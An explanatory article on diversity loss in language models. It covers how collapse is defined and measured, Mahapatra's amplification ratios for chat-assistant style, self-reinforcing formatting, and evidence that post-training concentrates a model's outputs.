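# Distributional collapse in language models: what an exaggerated writing style shows about lost diversity

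## What collapse, amplification and diversity mean for generated text

Chat assistants built on large language models have a recognisable writing style. When asked for an analysis of remote work, they tend to use headers, bullet points and a last paragraph that starts with "In conclusion", and they use very few semicolons. Researchers who count such features find that some are many times more frequent than in human prose and others are almost absent. They disagree about whether this exaggerated style means that the model has lost variety, and the word they use for that loss, "collapse", has at least four meanings in this literature.

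### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

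$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

For each prompt, the model defines a distribution over every reply it could give. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes this as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. Some paths through the tree produce the familiar assistant, and others produce refusals, other personas or gibberish. One reply is a single draw from the distribution, so it can't show whether the distribution is wide or narrow.

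The settings of the drawing program matter too. The model first gives each token a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with a parameter called temperature, $\tau$:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens. If one token is four times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is about ten times as probable at 0.6. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. The measured variety therefore depends on both the model and the sampling settings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended temperature for their base model was 1.0.

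Developers train a base model only to predict text. It continues a document well but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers written by people or other models. Preference optimisation trains it on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements without a separate reward model. A further stage of reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. For Olmo 3, an open family of models, Karouzos and colleagues report about 6 trillion tokens of main training for the base model. For the variant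 that reasons before answering, they report 2.3 million SFT examples from two other models, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so outsiders can measure at which stage variety disappears.

### Four things called collapse

"Collapse" sometimes means that a model's average use of a feature is far above or below the human average. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 stylistic features and described one model's extreme overuse of headers as a sign of "distributional collapse". The paper does not define the term, and it has no settled definition elsewhere. It best describes a severe loss of spread in the distribution of a model's outputs, which is different from a rise in an average.

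Most authors use "mode collapse" to mean a loss of variety among answers to one prompt. An example is the complaint that ChatGPT keeps returning to a handful of jokes when many others would do. The name comes from earlier work on image generators, where a "mode" was a cluster of similar examples in the training data and a collapsed generator reproduced only some of the clusters. Rios-Sialer notes that authors have used the term loosely since applying it to language models. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines it fairly precisely for reinforcement learning, as the model settling on a small region of possible outputs that scores well on the reward. Each output in that region may be good, so scoring the quality of one answer at a time doesn't reveal the collapse.

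Spread can also disappear across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, treat this separately from spread within one prompt. Per-input diversity is measured by comparing many outputs for the same prompt, and across-input diversity by comparing one output from each of many prompts. A model can have high diversity on one measure and low diversity on the other. If it always gives the same answer to a given question, it has no per-input diversity, but its answers to different questions may still vary widely. Another model might vary its arguments each time it answers a question but use the same five-part outline for every reply on every subject. Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity, while Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measured across-input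 diversity, so a result of one kind does not confirm or refute a result of the other.

Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse. It happens over successive generations of models, as each model learns from text the previous one wrote. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that frequencies in human text are heavy-tailed. The item of rank $i$ occurs at a rate proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so a great many items are rare but not negligible. In text from a model, this tail either stops at some rank or is thinner. This is partly because samples are finite, and an item much rarer than one in a million will probably be missing from a million examples. Low temperature and top-p sampling remove more. A model can show mode collapse without having learned from another model's text, but the two processes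 can occur together in practice because SFT often uses answers that other models wrote.

Even model collapse alone has no agreed definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Some are based on a model's error on real data, and differ over whether any increase counts or only a catastrophic or unbounded one. Others are based on changes in the shape of the distribution, such as variance falling towards zero, modes vanishing or blurring together, tails vanishing, or material appearing that never occurred in the real data. The choice of definition can determine whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained an image generator on data that included its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because they counted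 any increase. A second team looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also notes the lack of consensus and adds another definition, under which a model has collapsed if its parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true values with probability one. Either a drift in the average or a loss of spread would satisfy that condition. The names vary too. One manuscript on the effects of fine-tuning is titled *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on the ICLR conference website and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on the website of EleutherAI, a research group.

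"Shift" and "narrowing" are clearer terms than "collapse" and can usually replace it. A shift is a change in the average rate of a feature, and a narrowing is a fall in the variation between outputs, which can happen with or without a shift.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a case in which both occur and only one of them explains the result. Take $n$ numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw $n$ numbers from the fit, and repeat. Over many rounds the spread shrinks towards zero and the mean wanders away from where it began. A standard measure of the distance between two bell curves, the squared Wasserstein distance, separates the two effects:

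$$W^2 = (\mu_t - \mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma_0)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts mark round $t$ and the start. The expected distance grows without limit, and all of that unlimited growth comes from the wandering mean rather than the vanishing spread. A large and growing distance from the original distribution therefore does not measure lost variety, even when variety is being lost at the same time.

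### The amplification ratio

The number at the centre of the dispute about style is a comparison of two averages. For a feature $f$, such as a header or the phrase "delve into", the amplification ratio is

$$AR(f) = \frac{P_M(f)}{P_C(f)}$$

where $P_M(f)$ is the rate of the feature in the model's output and $P_C(f)$ its rate in a baseline corpus, meaning the human-written text that serves for comparison. If a model uses six bullet points per thousand words and the baseline has two, the ratio is 3. Mahapatra gives ratios as percentages, so that 100% means equal use and 16,853%, the average for headers, means about 169 times the baseline rate. A ratio below 1 means that the model under-uses the feature. Both rates pool all the texts together before the division, so the formula contains no term for how the feature varies from one text to the next.

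### Measures of diversity

Variation needs measures of its own, and researchers have a good many. Entropy is the most general. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The exponential, $e^H$, is easier to read because it is an effective number of outcomes. Four equally likely answers give 4. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the result is 1.18, only a little more than a single answer. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, borrow this quantity from ecology, where it describes the diversity of species, to count the effective number of different models in a population.

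Diversity can be measured over next tokens, words or whole answers, and the results can differ. *Attributing Mode Collapse* separates diversity in token predictions from diversity in finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) measures the entropy of the vocabulary that models use on a test of divergent thinking. It also uses a cruder measure, the share of the output made up of a model's ten most frequent words. That share averaged 25.5% before any intervention, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families tested.

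Lexical diversity is variety of words and word sequences. Its simplest measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. Guo and colleagues call it Unique-n. It falls as texts get longer, since any writer starts to repeat common words, and they therefore compute it on samples of a fixed size. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) deals with length by a formula instead. With $U$ different n-grams among $T$ in total, and a vocabulary of size $V$,

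$$EAD = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)}$$

The denominator is the number of different items that $T$ random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average. For a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 990 after 1,000 draws and about 43,200 after 100,000. The distinct-1 score of even perfectly random text would therefore drop from 0.99 to 0.43 just because the text is longer, while the EAD would stay at 1.

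Self-BLEU measures how much a model's outputs overlap. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the n-grams a translation shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU is the average score when each output is compared with the model's other outputs. A high value means that the outputs resemble one another, so unlike distinct-n and EAD, self-BLEU falls as diversity rises.

Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. Researchers usually measure it with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, the mean embedding distance is

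$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

that is, one minus the average similarity over all pairs. It is 0 when all the outputs have the same embedding and approaches 1 when they have little in common. Guo and colleagues divide the distance by two, so a 0.2 on their scale corresponds to a 0.4 in Karouzos and colleagues' results.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. Karouzos and colleagues put the pairwise similarities into a $K \times K$ table, divide it by $K$, and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which describe how many independent directions the outputs occupy. The score is then

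$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Sixteen identical outputs score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. Eight copies of one text and eight of another, unrelated text score 2. Karouzos and colleagues point out that this score is expected to agree with the mean embedding distance because both are calculated from the same table, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure logical diversity, using a classifier to judge whether pairs of outputs imply or contradict each other. Values near 0 mean that the outputs imply each other, and values above 1 mean that contradiction predominates.

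A high score on any of these measures is not good in itself. Guo and colleagues observe that a randomly initialised model, which produces nonsense, could have excellent lexical diversity. A lower score can also reflect an improvement, because a model that stops making arithmetic mistakes stops producing many different wrong answers. Where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute the mean embedding distance over all outputs and again over only the correct ones, to see how much variety the correct answers have lost. No measure of spread identifies which perspectives have disappeared, so a set of answers to a political question could score well and still leave out a whole side of the argument.

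### A hundred documents

An invented example shows how far the ratio and the spread can diverge. Suppose a baseline consists of 100 human documents of equal length. Ten of them have ten headers each, and the other 90 have none. The mean is 1 header per document and the standard deviation is 3. Two models each write 100 documents of the same length. Model X puts one header in every document. Model Y puts twenty headers in half of its documents and none in the rest.

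| | Headers per document | Mean | Amplification ratio | Standard deviation | Effective number of header counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 10 in ten documents, 0 in ninety | 1 | 1 (baseline) | 3 | 1.38 |
| Model X | 1 in every document | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model Y | 20 in fifty documents, 0 in fifty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

X matches human writing exactly on the ratio, but all its documents have the same number of headers, whereas human documents may have many or none. X has narrowed completely without shifting. Y has shifted, which gives it a large ratio, but its documents vary more than the human ones on both measures, the standard deviation and the effective number of header counts (the exponential of the entropy, shown in the last column). Someone who took large ratios as evidence of collapse would wrongly pick Y as the damaged model.

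Whether Y is less varied than the human text depends on the measure. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 3 for the human text and only 1 for Y, so Y is less varied by that measure. X's standard deviation is zero, so it shows no variation to rescale. The table doesn't measure content, so X's hundred documents might each make a different argument, and Y's might all make the same one.

### Three views of the exaggerated style

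Mahapatra argues that the extreme ratios are themselves evidence of distributional collapse. On this view, a model that uses headers at a hundred times the human rate must have concentrated its probability on a small part of the text it could write.

Others see the style as a symptom of mode collapse and blame post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of methods like RLHF and connects it with outputs that "start to sound the same". If so, the repeated headers and stock phrases are the visible part of a loss that also affects ideas.

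The remaining view is that the model has changed register, the variety of language that suits a situation. Headers, for example, are normal in a report but not in a short story. An assistant that mostly receives requests for explanation will write in the style of a report unless the prompt asks for something else, and it may still be able to write in other ways. Mahapatra's explanation of the ratios relies partly on such a change of context, so the paper can be cited for this view as well as the first.

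Four questions divide these views:

1. What do the ratios measure? The argument from ratios to collapse needs them to carry information about spread, and in the invented example they carry none.
2. When in training does the style appear? If a base model already writes this way in response to the same prompts, post-training cannot be the origin of the style, though it might still strengthen it.
3. Do style and content narrow together? Mode collapse should leave answers that resemble each other in meaning as well as in layout. A change of register is compatible with uniform layout and varied ideas.
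4. Can the missing variety be brought back? If a different prompt is enough to restore it, the model had kept its range and only its default had moved. If nothing short of retraining works, the loss is in the model's weights.

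## The case that extreme over-use of features is distributional collapse

Mahapatra argues for collapse by combining a large count of stylistic features with an explanation of how one list or header makes the next more likely. The argument needs this explanation because the ratios alone don't measure how much the outputs vary.

### What Mahapatra counted

Mahapatra wrote pattern-matching rules for the 24 features. Five are punctuation marks, such as the em dash and the semicolon, and ten are words or phrases, such as "delve into", "landscape" and "robust". The others are sentence openings ("However", "Certainly", "Absolutely"), structural elements (numbered lists, bullet points and headers) and groups of words that mark hedging, apology or a formal tone. These rules are easy to run and repeatable, but they match only surface forms, so the rule for "navigate" counts navigating a ship and navigating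 a career as the same feature.

The texts came from 13 released models. Ten are open models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and they include base models as well as instruction-tuned ones. The other three are commercial: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The abstract gives a total of 17, which probably includes four small models that Mahapatra trained for a separate experiment on keeping the next-token distribution spread out.)

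Each model produced 1,000 texts of up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 0.7. Mahapatra cycled through 15 prompts, which gives 66 or 67 texts per prompt. All 15 were for expository writing on subjects such as remote work, climate change and cryptocurrency regulation. For the baseline, Mahapatra applied the same rules to samples of the Pile and Dolma, two large text collections built for training language models.

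The average model had 19.9 of the 24 features outside a 10% tolerance, meaning that it used them less than 0.9 times or more than 1.1 times as often as the baseline. That is a strict test for a rare phrase, since a handful of extra occurrences can move its ratio by more than 10%. But most of the leading features are nowhere near the boundary:

| Feature | Average use, as % of baseline | Amplification ratio |
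|---|---|---|
| Headers | 16,853% | 169 |
| "In conclusion" | 5,048% | 50 |
| "Delve into" | 3,660% | 37 |
| Bullet points | 3,063% | 31 |
| "Landscape" | 2,891% | 29 |
| Numbered lists | 1,949% | 19 |
| "Navigate" | 958% | 9.6 |
| "Robust" | 684% | 6.8 |

By contrast, semicolon use was as low as 3.2% of the baseline rate. The highest rate was for headers in the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-Instruct, at 209,675% of the baseline, or about 2,100 times as high. The caption describes this result as "indicating distributional collapse".

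OLMo-Instruct also accounts for most of the header average. Its ratio is so high partly because Dolma, the corpus that goes with the OLMo models, contains hardly any headers. If 16,853% is a plain average over 13 models, the ratios add up to about 219,000%, and all but 9,400 of those points come from OLMo-Instruct. The other twelve models would then average about 785%. An eightfold over-use is still large, but it would put headers below bullet points and well below "in conclusion".

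The pattern does not depend much on model size. Mahapatra found only a weak rank correlation between a model's size and its divergence from the baseline (0.21, p = 0.49). The three commercial models used the features at 8 to 13 times the baseline rate on average. Those three are no longer current, and all come from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), a study of how models rewrite personal stories, was already using the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026.

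The choice of models can also affect the results for individual features. Mahapatra reports that models under-use em dashes, but four of the 13 models in that study are Meta's Llama models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of twelve instruction-tuned models, reports no em dashes in about 40,000 words from Llama models, while some models from other companies used them well above the human average.

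### Context shift

Mahapatra explains the ratios in two steps. A training corpus mixes many kinds of text, such as code, forum threads, fiction and legal documents, whereas people mostly ask a chat model to explain or analyse something. Formal, expository contexts are therefore much more common in deployment than in the corpus, a difference Mahapatra calls context shift. It would make headers and "in conclusion" more frequent even if the model wrote every kind of text exactly as people do.

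Context shift can only explain so much, and the limit is easy to work out. Suppose that one kind of text makes up a share $w$ of the corpus, and that a feature occurs in it at the rate $r$. The rate in the whole corpus is then at least $wr$. A model that writes only this kind of text, and uses the feature at the human rate, has an amplification ratio of at most

$$AR \le \frac{r}{wr} = \frac{1}{w}$$

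If exposition is 10% of the corpus, context shift alone cannot push any ratio above 10. For it to produce the average ratio for bullet points, 31, the relevant kind of text can be at most about 3% of the corpus, and for "in conclusion" at most 2%. Such shares are possible if the kind of text is narrow, such as the formatted explanatory essay rather than exposition in general. Otherwise, the model must be using the feature more than people do in the same kind of text, which context shift cannot explain.

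### Absorbing stylistic states

Mahapatra's second step is that formatting reinforces itself within a reply. Headers and lists are low-entropy features, meaning that they leave few likely continuations. After "1." and a first item, "2." is a very probable next line, and a reply with two headers will probably have a third. Each addition makes the text look more like a structured document, which makes further structure more likely, and the effect accumulates over a long answer. Mahapatra calls these self-reinforcing patterns absorbing stylistic states.

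The term "absorbing state" comes from the theory of Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. An absorbing state is one that the process can never leave. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) treats text generation as a Markov chain over words, in which the absorbing state is the marker that ends the text. A list is better described as sticky than absorbing, since models do finish their lists and go back to paragraphs.

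A chain with two states, prose and list, shows how much stickiness can do. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that when people write, a sentence of prose is followed by a list item with probability 0.002, and a list item by another with probability 0.8. For a model, suppose the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.95. If $a$ is the probability of entering a list and $s$ the probability of staying in it, the long-run share of sentences in lists is

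$$\frac{a}{a + (1 - s)}$$

This gives 1% for people and 29% for the model. The higher chance of entering alone would raise the share to only 9%, and the higher chance of staying alone would raise it to only 4%, so the large ratio requires both. The higher chance of entering corresponds roughly to context shift, and the higher chance of staying to the absorbing state.

The share also takes time to build up. If both writers start in prose, the chance that a later sentence belongs to a list develops as follows:

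| Steps after the opening sentence | People | Model | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 14.7% | 17 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 21.9% | 22 |
| 50 | 1.0% | 27.8% | 28 |

If the mechanism is real, the ratio should be higher late in an answer than near its beginning. A change of context alone would not cause this rise, except in features like "in conclusion" that belong at the end. Mahapatra pools whole outputs, which average about 300 tokens, so the published ratios can't show whether the ratio rises within an answer.

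### Evidence for self-reinforcement

Older evidence suggests that language models reinforce their own patterns. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then fed it a single sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token at every repetition. One earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, though the probabilities rose faster and further for sentences to which the model had initially assigned a higher probability.

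Repeating a sentence word for word is very different from writing another bullet point, and how often a model does it depends heavily on the decoding method. Repetition loops are worst under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that self-reinforcement during ordinary generation remained strong under greedy decoding, while random sampling largely removed it. Mahapatra's models generated text by sampling at temperature 0.7, which gave them some protection from these loops.

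More recent work gives better support, because it measures entropy rather than repetition. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took a fixed context, appended one token of their choice to it, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The surprise of a token is $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. With $H$ for the entropy before the token and $\Delta H$ for the change, the results fitted

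$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was about the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. A token less surprising than expected made the model more certain about what followed. In a test of whether this was cause and effect, shifting both models' internal activations towards patterns associated with low surprise lowered entropy, and shifting them towards high surprise raised it.

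This makes temperature important. At temperature 1, the average surprise of a sampled token equals the entropy, so in the base model, where $\beta$ was near zero, the upward and downward changes should roughly cancel. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the base model's entropy stayed about flat over a long text. Below temperature 1, the program picks likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities specify, and entropy fell as the text went on. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises the first to about 0.88, and the average surprise drops to about 22% below the entropy. Some of the self-reinforcement in Mahapatra's experiment may therefore come from the sampling setting rather than from the model.

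Another result from Asvin G. and Lindsey fits Mahapatra's account less well. Under chat formatting, $\beta$ was strongly negative for the instruction-tuned model, so its entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The instruction-tuned model's predictions were also more certain on its own replies than on those of other models, and the base model showed no such difference. Mahapatra concludes from a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models that alignment training does not cause the stylistic divergence. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, not headers or bullet points, so they don't directly contradict that comparison, but the tendency they found to settle into a low-entropy state was much stronger after post-training.

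Mahapatra also cites *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025), which connects structure with lost variety. The researchers gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks in two forms, once as a bare instruction and once with the instruction inside the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Across nine tasks, the bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 pairings of model and task. In one set of story completions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mean embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The template also lowered entropy early in the reply, and for a news-writing task it reduced the variation in length and number of sentences.

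Yun and colleagues then removed the structure piece by piece. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it below that of the bare instruction. A light structural cue can thus narrow both the form and the content of what follows. But the cue in these experiments was in the prompt, and it identified the model as an assistant. The experiments don't settle whether a bullet point in the model's own reply has a similar effect, which is the question that matters for absorbing stylistic states.

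### Why a self-reinforcing state would count as collapse

Mahapatra treats each feature as a probe of where the model has put its probability. The best argument for calling a self-reinforcing state a loss of spread uses a standard identity, the chain rule for entropy. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $Y$ made of tokens $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$,

$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[H(Y_t \mid x, Y_1, \ldots, Y_{t-1})\right]$$

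The entropy of the distribution over whole replies is the sum of the average entropies at each token. If lists make the next token more predictable and also keep the model writing lists for longer, the sum falls and the distribution over replies narrows. In a reply of 300 tokens, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 nats in the average entropy per token lowers the total by 30 nats, which shrinks the effective number of different replies by a factor of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. Someone who thinks of a model as a distribution over texts has good reason to call that a collapse, even if every reply reads well.

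The argument works only if lists have low entropy as well as being frequent. In the two-state example, people write prose 99% of the time, so their layout is almost entirely predictable. The model's mix of 71% prose and 29% lists is more varied, with an effective number of 1.8 layouts against 1.06 for people. Any loss of diversity therefore has to come from inside the lists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prose sentence has 50 effective ways to begin and a list item has 5. Averaging the entropy over the whole text and converting back gives about 49 effective openings for people and 26 for the model. If list items had as many openings as prose sentences, the average would be 50 for both, and the model could use lists 29 times as often as people without losing any diversity of this kind.

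Mahapatra did not measure this for the 13 models. The preprint gives average and maximum rates for the features, and the low entropy of lists and headers is part of its explanation, not one of its results. A smaller number of possible replies also doesn't show what kind of variety was lost, since most of those trillions of replies would be rewordings of one another.

It is also unclear how permanent any collapse is. *The Last Fingerprint* compared about 10,000 words from each of twelve models under ordinary instructions with the same amount under an instruction to write prose. The prose instruction removed all or nearly all headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists in every model. This doesn't refute self-reinforcement, because in the two-state chain a model that never starts a list produces none, however likely it would be to continue one. But it means that the states depend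 on the prompt, and that any collapse is in the model's default output.

Mahapatra acknowledges several limits. The matching rules favour precision over recall, so they miss some instances of a feature. The prompts cover only expository English, so the results may not carry over to other languages, registers or subjects. The attempt to correct the problem in training used only one small model. Most importantly for the collapse view, Mahapatra says that context shift and absorbing states are consistent with the results but not causally verified. Controlled interventions and probing of internal activations are left to future work.

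One such intervention, which would be fairly simple, is to start replies to the same prompt with either a short list or a paragraph on the same points, and let the model finish them. In the invented chain for the model, a sentence ten steps later has a 63% chance of being in a list after the list opening and a 15% chance after the paragraph opening. With the figures for people, the chances are 11% and 1%. A lasting gap would confirm that lists are sticky. To find out whether lists also narrow the distribution, a researcher would have to check whether the continuations of the list opening are more like one another than the continuations of the paragraph opening are.

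## The case that a narrow style is a symptom of mode collapse from post-training

Mahapatra attributes the exaggerated style to context shift and self-reinforcing lists. Other researchers attribute it to post-training, which they believe concentrates a model's probability on a few well-liked answers to each prompt. The mathematics behind this view is better developed than the evidence connecting it to style.

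### How the term reached chat models

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as Janus, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. Janus compared davinci, a base model from OpenAI, with text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", davinci's answers varied widely. text-davinci-002 almost always said that the question has no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. For a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much sharper peak at 97.

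Janus doubted that a low temperature alone explained this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. When Janus changed words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, the text usually returned to nearly the same ending. Janus called such endings attractors, and also relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model that researchers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment and whose stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

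The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Janus removed the phrase after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. The best-known early example of collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from some other kind of post-training. In March 2023, the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* disputed the link between RLHF and collapse. One reader replied that ChatGPT kept writing rhyming verse when asked for unrhymed poems, which davinci and text-davinci-002 could both produce easily.

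Kirk and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of models after SFT and after RLHF. RLHF made the models better at handling inputs unlike their training data. It also made their summaries less diverse, both within and across prompts, by several lexical and semantic measures. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following. This makes it harder to attribute chat style to a loss of diversity from RLHF, since a request for an analysis of remote work is an instruction.

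### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger set of assistants. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity of the sentence embeddings over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They also tried min-p sampling, which adjusts its cut-off to the model's confidence, at temperature 2.0, and 61.2% of the similarities were still above 0.8.

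Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When Jiang and colleagues pooled all the answers to a request and picked the 50 most similar, these came from about eight models on average.

Mode collapse alone doesn't explain why different models give similar answers, because each model could collapse onto a different one. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with text from other models as possible causes, but they don't settle the question. They mainly compared models that had already been post-trained, so their results can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the original training data.

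The similarity scores also need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those answers are mostly to different requests and would differ anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they share ideas. This baseline doesn't explain the whole effect, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows how similar 50 human answers to the same request would be.

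The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found that the answers mostly compared time to either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. In a set of answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The corrected description fits mode collapse rather well, because one answer has most of the probability and the alternatives are rare. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

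### What reward training aims at

A short calculation shows why training on rewards could produce such a distribution. In RLHF, the developer wants high rewards but does not want the model to drift too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of reply $y$ under the new model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ its reward. Training tries to maximise

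$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, written $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the developer penalises a departure from the reference.

To find the best possible $\pi$, define

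$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and putting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$ and the divergence can't be negative, $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This optimum is the reference probability times an exponential of the reward, normalised. DPO's target distribution has the same form.

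The normalising constant drops out when we compare two replies, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If $a$ scores 0.3 more than $b$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favour of $a$ are multiplied by $e^3$, or about 20. The table shows how this depends on $\beta$ for two replies that start out equally likely.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | New share of the lower-scoring reply |
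|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.7% |
| 0.01 | about 11 trillion | about 1 in 11 trillion |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse mainly to the training objective. The objective's target distribution turns small differences in reward into exponential differences in probability, and when $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is as low as 0.001, the target is in effect a single solution. A model that has lost its variety may therefore have been optimised correctly, which contradicts the common explanation that training got stuck or explored too little.

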